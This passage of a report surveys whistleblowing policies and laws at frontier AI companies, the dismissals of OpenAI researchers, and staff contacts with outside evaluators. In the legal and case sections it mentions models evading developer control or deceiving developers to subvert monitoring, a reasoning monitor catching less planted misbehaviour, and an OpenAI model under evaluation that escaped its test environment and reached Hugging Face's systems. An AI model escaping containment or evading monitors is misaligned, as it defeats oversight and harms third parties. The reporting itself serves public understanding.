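None of these three companies had published a full whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Most of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind and xAI comes from a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, sent to developers for its AI Safety Index.

Google DeepMind described a strong system in which staff could report to a board member or committee, an ethics officer or an independent third party. It said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators if it misses those deadlines. Google's public code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but employees' families, lawyers and prospective colleagues cannot check the rest of DeepMind's account.

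xAI reported much less. Its staff can report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a government authority, and the company listed no route to the board. Its policy explicitly covers violations of law, but none of the other concerns on the questionnaire, such as breaches of the company's safety framework or pressure to suppress a concern. xAI accepts anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection for the sender.

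Meta did not answer the questionnaire, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was the only one of five American companies to refuse. Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. The code describes some channels, including an integrity line, and forbids retaliation.

| Company | Published policy | Route to the board | Feedback to the filer |
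|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General policy | If Compliance or an investigator escalates the report | Update within 30 days for misconduct; no deadline for safety concerns |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its scaling policy | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of substantiated, material risks | No deadline in the scaling policy |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct only | Direct, by its own account | Outcome within 90 days, by its own account |
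| Meta | Code of conduct only | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| xAI | None | None listed in its answers | No deadline, by its own account |

The questionnaire answers need some caution, because companies chose from set options and outsiders could not check most of the answers against the documents. OpenAI, for instance, claimed "full" protection for disclosures to external parties, which in the question included journalists and civil-society groups, but the note it added mentioned only government agencies. Google DeepMind answered that its contract clauses limited only public disclosure and left staff free to speak internally or to regulators. That may well have been accurate, but the answer did not mention that some staff had signed a lifetime ban on criticism.

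### The campaign to publish the policies

When AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). The campaign had more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, academics and legal experts. They wanted companies to publish their policies first and then evidence of how well the policies work, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation.

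OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI sent the company a critique of the policy. In January 2026 OpenAI released a 13-page revision, which at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations by AIWI's count. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before the critique arrived, so AIWI's influence is hard to judge.

Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. AIWI praised it as the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The praise seems generous, since the campaign had been pressing the company for five months and California was about to require large developers to run an anonymous channel.

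Google pointed the Future of Life Institute to its code of conduct and said it also had several internal policies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that Google's openness about its whistleblower policy was an example of progress, although his institute recorded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy. In July 2025, the institute recorded that xAI kept its policy secret because it applied only to xAI employees. Most staff policies apply only to employees, but secrecy prevents people who are deciding whether to join the company from reading the policy first. Meta gave no public explanation.

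Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. The article does not name the company, so the letter can't be attributed to any one of the five.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies, but it gives no percentage or sample size. People who answer a whistleblower charity's questions may also be unusually wary of their employers, so the claim is a reason to run a proper survey and little more. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire doesn't show what employees think because it went to companies, not their staff.

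Evidence from other industries gives staff some reason to be wary of reporting concerns internally. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If the 75 per cent held for all whistleblowers, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not: (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3. This is only a rough indication, because the two figures describe different groups. Part of the gap also exists because employers can't punish people for tips they never hear about.

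The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers must act for the company. This advice is sensible for someone with evidence of fraud, but it fits an AI safety concern less well when no regulator has the power to act on the concern and the quickest remedy is for a colleague to rerun a test.

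### Two older designs

Two US government bodies have run formal dissent channels for decades, and each has offered something that AI companies have not publicly promised.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy. Under the department's long-standing rules, employees send a signed message to the Policy Planning Staff, which passes it to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The Policy Planning Staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals but don't provide for an independent panel or publication.

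Dissenters have seldom won a change of policy along with the written reply. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest by twenty American officials against their government's silence over killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon kept his policy and had Blood removed from his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order them. In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the Kabul embassy warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and it did a month later. The public learned of that message from the press, and the department let senior members of Congress read it only in 2023, after a subpoena.

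The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, lets employees file a "differing professional opinion" against an established staff position. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who were not involved in the decision, and the filer can propose candidates for one of the seats. After the panel reports, the manager issues a written decision, which the filer can appeal. The commission publishes a summary of the outcome, and the filer can ask it to release the case file with sensitive material removed.

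Michael Peck, formerly the lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that key equipment could survive shaking from nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. But the commission released the file, so outside seismologists and the plant's critics could read his argument and the reasons for rejecting it.

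The State Department's rules would guarantee the engineer at OpenAI a substantive answer, and the nuclear commission's would also bring in reviewers with no stake in the launch. A company could adopt either set of rules and keep its right to decide. A panel that takes months would be too slow for a launch next week, and a published file would need heavy redaction to protect trade secrets, but a company could still give written reasons.

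### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

A promise not to retaliate is hardest to judge when the company gives an unrelated reason for a dismissal. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president in charge of product policy, for alleged discrimination. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, which Altman had announced in October 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026), she was concerned about users' well-being and children's safety.

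OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the story the following month, and Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) summarises its report. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

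The order of events fits both accounts. An executive who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company that wants to remove a critic can take a weak complaint more seriously than it otherwise would. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the colleague's complaint, the investigator's notes, and records of how OpenAI treated similar complaints against executives who had not opposed a product. Employers normally keep these records private, partly to protect the person who complained. A court could order OpenAI to produce them only if somebody sued.

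The case also shows a difficulty with OpenAI's policy. Staff may report discrimination and other misconduct under it, so the company that promises to protect people who raise concerns also judges complaints against them. Any large employer has to do both, so it matters whether the investigators answer to the executives the employee criticised. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also dispute the company's reasons, which outsiders are no better able to check.

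### What reaches the public

An internal channel informs only the company, even when it works perfectly. Customers and regulators may never learn that OpenAI cut the tests short, whether it repeats them because of the engineer's report or rejects the report. Anthropic comes closest to an exception, since it says it "may provide public notice" of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but it decides whether to do so.

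Publishing the number of reports would help a little. AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its channel, in a review with the evaluation organisation METR. But counts are hard to interpret. A year without reports may mean that staff had no complaints or that they didn't trust the channel, and only a staff survey could distinguish the two.

Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism allows a rare comparison between private and public pressure. By Kirsch's account, his internal disclosure about the clause changed nothing, but nine days after he and Liguori went public, Google promised not to enforce it against departing staff. Google may already have been preparing the change, but staff watching had little reason to credit the internal report.

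## What whistleblower laws protect, and what they leave out

When an internal report doesn't lead to action, an employee can take it outside the company, and whistleblower law then determines whether the company may punish her for it. Each law protects only certain people who report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. An employee who chooses the wrong recipient can lose her protection even if her warning is honest and correct.

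Most whistleblower laws have the same six parts:

- the people covered, who may be employees only or may include contractors and former staff;
- the subject matter, which is usually a breach of law and sometimes also a danger that breaks no law;
- the belief required, which is typically that the employee has reasonable grounds for what she reports, so that a sensible mistake doesn't cost her protection;
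- the permitted recipients, such as a manager, a regulator or, under stricter conditions, the press;
- the remedy, such as reinstatement, lost pay or damages;
- the burden of proof, meaning who has to prove why the company acted.

The burden of proof matters most in disputes like Ryan Beiermeister's, where the company gives an unrelated reason for a dismissal. Under many American statutes, the employee only has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without that rule, she would have to prove the company's motive largely from records the company holds.

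### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places heavier duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, based on public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now because companies have since trained bigger models.

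Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code already gave all employees of these companies the right to report breaches of law to a government agency, and SB 53 added to the breaches they can report. A large developer now breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own published safety framework. Any frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, employees can therefore correct their company's public statements about its safety framework, though only by reporting to the authorities.

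If a report of danger involves no breach of the law, SB 53 protects it only when it comes from a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A broad reading would include much of the information-security staff, since theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. Companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but neither reading protects contractors unless a court treats them as employees.

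An earlier draft of the bill protected any "employee" who reported a critical risk, according to a California Legislature analysis, but in the analysis of a later version the term is "covered employee". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. "Illusion" fairly describes what the law offers an engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule. It is too strong for the law as a whole, because every employee can still report a breach.

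A covered employee also needs a danger of the right kind. She must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

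- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some serious harms. If a person directs a model to attack a hospital network, the attack has human oversight and may fall outside the definition, no matter how many patients die. A chatbot that worsened the delusions of thousands of users, one at a time, would probably not count either, because there would be no single incident.

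Covered employees may report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct it. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, the state body that receives companies' incident reports. An employee who assumes that office is the right place to send a warning could have to argue over whether she is still protected.

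Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the person who filed a report every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for answering a safety concern, so the monthly update is a gain for staff who qualify for it. Employers must also give employees written notice of their rights each year and have them acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) praises this effort to remind staff of their rights but, as the title suggests, is critical of the law overall.

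An employee may use the anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who properly reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if her manager works out who she is and punishes her.

If a company retaliates, a covered employee can seek damages and a court order against it. Once she shows that her report contributed to how the company treated her, SB 53 puts the heavier burden of proof on the company. But the state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for breaking the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from the threat of a lawsuit.

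The courts may have to decide who counts as a covered employee. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for whistleblower retaliation under older California law. He said it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the case depends on which explanation the court accepts, the burden of proof could matter a good deal.

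### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets safety duties for frontier developers but has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower chapter. Staff in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. It protects current and former employees and many individual contractors who report a breach of law, or a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Section 740 has no threshold of 50 casualties, and a danger to one person can be enough.

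Before going to a public body, a New York employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected staff who report substantial and specific dangers as well as breaches of law. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists, a test that is easier to meet than New York's. Breaches of SB 315 also become reportable under the act because they are breaches of state law.

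Neither law will help most of the people who build frontier models, because employment rights usually depend on where someone works, and many of these people work in California. Two researchers with the same job at the same company could report the same danger, one that breaks no law, and have quite different rights because one of them works in the New York office.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. SB 53 does not protect relatives. The Institute for Law & AI considers this gap a strong deterrent to whistleblowing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

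The EU's whistleblower directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended this protection to reports about breaches of that act. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that "defeats the object or the purpose" of the rules. An employee may therefore be protected when reporting that a company followed the wording of a rule but avoided its purpose.

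The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad enough that an employee who thinks a new training method will undermine the company's safeguards can plausibly say that the company is failing to mitigate a systemic risk. If she has reasonable grounds to believe this, she keeps her protection even if the authorities later decide that the company complied.

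She may report internally or go straight to an authority. The authority should acknowledge her report within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public if she has tried an authority and it hasn't acted in time. She can also go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, that the authority probably wouldn't deal with the matter, or that it would expose her to retaliation. If the employer then harms her, a court presumes that her report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. She can't sign these rights away.

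The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office. For about the first eight months, people who reported breaches of the AI Act alone had secrecy but not the directive's protection. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too, but it will do little to help her if her Californian employer finds out and fires her.

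### Britain

British law also protects reports of dangers to health or safety that are legal, but the "more probable than not" test makes this protection hard to use for future AI risks. The worker must also make the report to the right recipient.

Telling the employer is easiest. A worker can also go to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other bodies on a statutory list, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that her information is substantially true. But Britain has no general AI regulator, so she has to find a body whose remit fits, such as the Health and Safety Executive for dangers arising from work or the Information Commissioner for personal data. Neither is an obvious choice for a concern that a model might escape its developer's control in two years.

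The law allows disclosure to a journalist under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances, and not act for personal gain. She must also have a recognised reason for going outside the company, such as having already raised the matter with her employer or reasonably expecting punishment if she does. The conditions are looser for an "exceptionally serious" failure. If the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, a tribunal can award compensation without a cap. That test is harder to meet than the American one, which requires only that the disclosure was a contributing factor.

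### The federal bill

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI workers. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The bill defines "employer" broadly enough to include a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as the company that built the model.

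The bill covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The second half of that definition covers lawful conduct, but the report must be about the company's failure to respond to a danger rather than the danger itself. If an employee finds a danger and goes to Congress before anyone else at the company has heard of it, the company may argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be wise to tell a manager first and keep a record. The first half has a smaller gap. A company that breaks only SB 53 has broken no federal law, so an employee who reports this under the federal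 bill would also need to show that the company failed to respond to a danger.

Under the bill, an employee could take a report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to address the problem. The bill doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside safety organisations.

An employee who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill is less clear about lost equity. Doubling back pay would not help a former employee whose shares the company blocked from sale after she left. She would have to claim the loss as compensation or rely on the power to order "any other appropriate remedy".

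No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into private arbitration first. That goes further than releasing people from old non-disparagement clauses, because it would also block new waivers, however well drafted. It also goes further than SEC Rule 21F-17, which applies only to reports about securities law.

An employee who relied on the bill would first have to complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure that the bill borrows from an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline. She could sue only if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits, not to the initial complaint. Unless Congress changes the text, an employee who waited a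 year to complain would probably lose her claim.

Supporters have also asked for improvements. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the bill the strongest proposal available but think it misses some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. Koch founded AIWI, so he has spent a good deal of time with the people the bill is for. The three praise an amendment that Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced to the annual defence bill in June 2026 for extending protection to contractors. Grassley's original text already covers contractors, so the amendment's advantage is that Congress nearly always passes a defence bill.

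The bill offers no financial reward either, as Legal 500 notes. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, which can make up for a ruined career. That model is hard to apply to dangers that break no law, because there is no penalty to share.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating what to include in the defence bill at the start of December. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

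Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House in November and has proposed federal whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would also protect whistleblowers.

Some federal proposals could also take protection away. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with its own whistleblower protections, would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). If Congress suspended SB 53's safety duties, Californian staff would no longer have breaches of those duties to report, and would be worse off unless the federal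 law gave them something as good.

| Law | Who has protection | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Recipients outside the company | The press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and Labor Code | Employees; only "covered employees" for lawful dangers | Only a catastrophic risk | For lawful dangers, the attorney general or a federal authority; for breaches, any government agency | No |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Public bodies, usually after telling the employer | No |
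| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Government and law enforcement agencies | No |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | National authorities, the AI Office | Under conditions |
| UK, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including many agency staff | Yes, if danger to health or safety is likely | Prescribed persons within their remit | Under stricter conditions |
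| US federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | No |

### One researcher, three choices

In a hypothetical case, a researcher works on the safety team of a large frontier developer. The company plans to train its next model to write out less of its reasoning, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. In a small trial, a tool that monitors this reasoning caught 60 per cent of planted misbehaviour, down from 90 per cent. The plan breaks no law and doesn't contradict the company's published safety framework. Her managers have seen the results and decided to go ahead.

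Suppose first that she posts on social media that training methods of this kind are dangerous, and cites only published research. None of the whistleblower laws protects her. The American laws don't cover disclosures to the general public. The EU directive protects people who reveal information about breaches that they acquired through work, and British law requires a disclosure of information. She has only given an opinion about facts that anyone could read. Her employer can't accuse her of leaking, but it may still be able to dismiss her unless another rule protects her, such as those covering political opinion and joint action at work.

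Now suppose she reports the trial results to a regulator. In California, her place on the safety team probably makes her a covered employee, and the law covers reports to the attorney general. The harder requirement is that she have reasonable cause to believe the weaker monitoring creates a material risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, for example because the model could escape the company's control. A fall from 90 to 60 per cent on planted tests shows that the monitor has become worse, but it doesn't show that the model would do anything terrible unobserved. Her case would be much stronger if other tests had found that the model tries to copy itself to outside computers.

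This would be easier under New York and Illinois law because she could describe a substantial and specific danger without estimating casualties, though she would still have to explain how the weaker monitoring could hurt someone. New York's duty to tell the employer first would not stop her, since her managers already know and have refused to act. The federal bill would probably protect her if it became law, because the managers' decision to proceed is arguably a failure to respond appropriately. They would say they had considered the risk and accepted it, and a court would have to decide whether that was appropriate.

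In the EU, her best option is to report a suspected failure to mitigate systemic risk. She is protected if she has reasonable grounds to think that the plan breaches the AI Act or defeats the Act's purpose, even if the plan turns out to be lawful. If she is sure that it is lawful in every respect, she has no breach to report. In Britain, she doesn't need a breach of law, but she must reasonably believe that the results tend to show that someone's safety is likely to be in danger. That test may be hard to meet, because many safety researchers would put the chance of serious harm from a single training decision well below half. She must also find a regulator with the right remit.

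Finally, suppose she gives the results to a journalist. The American laws and the federal bill don't protect this, even if she could safely have sent the same pages to a government agency. In the EU, she would be protected only if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and if either an authority had failed to act in time or one of the grounds for going public at once applied. In Britain, having already raised the matter internally would help her meet one of the conditions for going to the press, but she would still have to show a likely danger and convince a tribunal that it was reasonable to give a journalist confidential test results.

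Several of these answers would change if the facts were slightly different. If the company's published framework had promised to keep the model's reasoning readable enough to monitor, the plan would breach SB 53, and any employee could report it to a government agency without estimating casualties. Under California's *Labor Code section 1107*, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company had not disclosed such an incident by the deadline, she could report that failure as a breach.

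This gives companies an incentive to promise little about safety, since the more specific their published promises are, the more their staff can lawfully report.

### Whether the law should protect reports of lawful danger

Supporters of broader protection argue that illegality is the wrong test for a technology that legislators have barely begun to regulate. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, organisations backing the federal bill wrote that past whistleblowers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation for its hacking ability broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and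 warned a government body. She might well have been unable to point to a breach of law until it was too late.

Congress has often written whistleblower laws for single industries. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy and airlines among the examples.

Opponents worry that a standard like "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for employers to know in advance what they may do. Safety teams argue about danger every day, and if every researcher who loses such an argument can claim protection, managers may hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has ever sent a worried email. The standard has a history in American law, however. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. Although having too few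 officers is not a crime, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, after considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

Those three factors would be useful to a judge in an AI case, though much harder to apply. Chambers could point to traffic accidents on a particular road, whereas the researcher would have a trial result and a theory about a model that doesn't exist yet. SB 53's drafters tried to solve the problem with numbers, but these only look more precise, because nobody can reliably say whether a training decision will lead to 40 deaths or 60. An employee in California therefore has to guess, and her protection may depend on that guess. The Institute for Law & AI worries this will have a chilling effect. New York's less exact standard seems easier for an honest employee to use.

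The other objection, that staff would give away trade secrets, is a strong reason not to protect every leak to a newspaper but a weaker reason to stop someone from telling an official in confidence. American laws already address it by limiting who may receive a report. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from trade-secret claims when they confidentially tell a government official about a suspected breach of law, but the immunity does not clearly extend to dangers that break no law. The federal bill would forbid the researcher's employer from dismissing her for reporting the training plan, but it wouldn't clearly stop the company from suing her for revealing a trade secret in the report, a gap Congress could close by adding one sentence.

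Even a fully protected report may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An official who agreed with the researcher's report might therefore have no power to delay the training run.

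## Sharing concerns with outside evaluators and safety organisations

Outside evaluators have no legal power, but they can usually follow a technical argument, whereas government officials may lack the expertise to judge a warning about a frontier model. Some evaluators also publish what they find. The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Many safety researchers talk to METR as part of their job, so most staff who do so aren't whistleblowers in the ordinary sense.

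### Why safety staff talk to outsiders

Some of this contact is joint research. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. They argued that it offers a "rare glimpse" of how AI agents make decisions and that developers should preserve it. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

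Companies also need outsiders when something goes wrong, because a company that investigates itself has an incentive to reach a mild conclusion. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine internal records. But outsiders can't make much sense of agent logs unless an insider explains them.

Commitments between companies require still more discussion, because a developer that gives up a faster but less readable model design may fall behind rivals that use it. Researchers who want the whole industry to avoid the design therefore have to find out whether other companies would agree, and on what terms.

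Evaluators want to talk to staff as well as read documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In an interview, staff can describe objections that their team rejected and never wrote down.

### Where an exchange becomes a leak

Evaluators often need the same facts that a company most wants to keep from competitors. Suppose METR asks an engineer why a monitoring system missed a group of misbehaving agents. She may have permission to discuss the failure but not the model's design. If the system missed the agents because the new model is designed to write out less of its reasoning, she can't explain the failure without revealing something about the model's architecture.

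The people a staff member talks to may also change roles. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque models and publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR then contracted him to help analyse OpenAI's logs, and later hired him. An OpenAI researcher might properly tell him something for the investigation that she could not tell him as a campaigner, but he would still know it after changing roles.

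METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the evaluator's precautions, which include preapproved devices, strict login rules and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access. These make it harder to steal files from METR, but they don't cover a conversation between two people on their personal phones.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

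Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says he also worked on it. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so safety work can catch up, according to a letter the three later wrote.

Balesni also sought support for an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about this proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

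OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and, by his own account, on the encrypted app Signal.

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team questioned several employees and asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the chats between the two men. The investigators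 found that some of the three employees had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The same day, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the researchers.

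All three gave their own accounts on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints his post in full. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied leaking any.

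Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately without sharing the contents.

Their joint letter went to the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to Engadget, they denied being the source of The Information's story and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside auditors. They also asked for clear rules on working with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on the blog TheZvi, calls this a key early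 test of whether OpenAI wants to undo the chilling effect.

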